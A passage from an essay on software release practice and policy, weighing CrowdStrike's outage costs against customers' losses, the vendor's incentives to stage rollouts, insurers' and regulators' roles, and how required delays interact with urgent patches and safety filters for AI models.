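Insurers could usefully check a vendor's release practice, since they see many of its customers and have money at stake. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require regular tests of an agent's performance and consider which standards an outside auditor has checked it against. But a test covers only the version tested. If the vendor changes the agent every week, the insurer learns more from how the vendor releases changes than from last quarter's test score.

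### What the vendor pays

CrowdStrike's own costs from the outage are small compared with its customers' losses. After insurance, it recorded costs of $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025, $117.7 million in the next financial year, and $18.1 million in the quarter to April 2026. The total of about $196 million is less than 4 percent of the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated for Fortune 500 companies alone.

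If staging prevented one such outage every ten years, it would be worth $540 million a year to those customers and about $20 million a year to the vendor. At a cost of $50 million a year, staging would save the customers far more than it cost, but the vendor would lose $30 million a year.

The comparison is rough. The $196 million excludes lost or delayed sales and the discounts and free products that CrowdStrike gave customers. Delta could also still win a large sum. CrowdStrike says new sales have taken longer to close since the outage, but it also says it has kept a high share of its customers' spending. In August 2026 it raised its financial forecast for the year, though the adjusted profit figures in that forecast exclude the costs of the outage.

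Customers might pay more for a vendor that stages its changes, but they usually can't tell which vendors do. A careful vendor therefore has higher costs and gets no commercial benefit from them until a rival fails. Big customers can write the checklist into their contracts, but the furniture retailer probably has to accept the standard terms. A regulator or trade association could ask each vendor the questions once and publish the answers.

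Customers may also do too little themselves. Nagaraj and Lee model firms that can spread damage from a cyberattack to one another. In their model, each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the others, and the shortfall grows with the amount of harm the firm could spread. They see this as an argument for regulation, though the argument depends on the firms being connected.

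Schneier and Raghavan also want regulation, but they doubt that a fixed list of tests would be enough, because software keeps changing and nobody can describe unknown faults in advance. They want the law to require companies to deliberately break their own systems and repair what fails. Their doubt about fixed lists is fair and applies to any checklist, including the table above, because a vendor could have rings, bake times and written limits and still measure the wrong things. The test with a deliberately faulty change is the best protection against this, because the vendor can't pass it by producing documents.

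### When a required delay does harm

Requiring every update to wait would sometimes help attackers, because they can learn of a flaw from the patch that repairs it. For this reason, CISA, FBI and ACSC are wary of customers staying a version or two behind for safety, and they want vendors to earn trust by deploying updates better rather than more slowly. This is in slight tension with their advice to let customers control the schedule, since a customer with that control can leave a known flaw unpatched for months.

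A regulator can avoid most of the problem by requiring a check before each expansion of a rollout without setting how long the vendor must wait. An urgent patch might then run on 1 percent of the fleet for an hour, and a new system prompt for a week. The vendor would record who shortened the wait and why. An auditor could look at how often this happened, since the ordinary procedure protects very little if half of a vendor's changes are emergencies.

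Contracts can make a similar distinction between new models and urgent safety filters. The retailer has good reason to want the right to delay a new model until after its busiest season. It has much less reason to delay a safety filter that blocks a jailbreak already in circulation, and the vendor may reasonably refuse to allow a delay, since attackers can practise on a single unprotected customer. The vendor can still send the filter to a few customers first and tell the retailer when to expect it.
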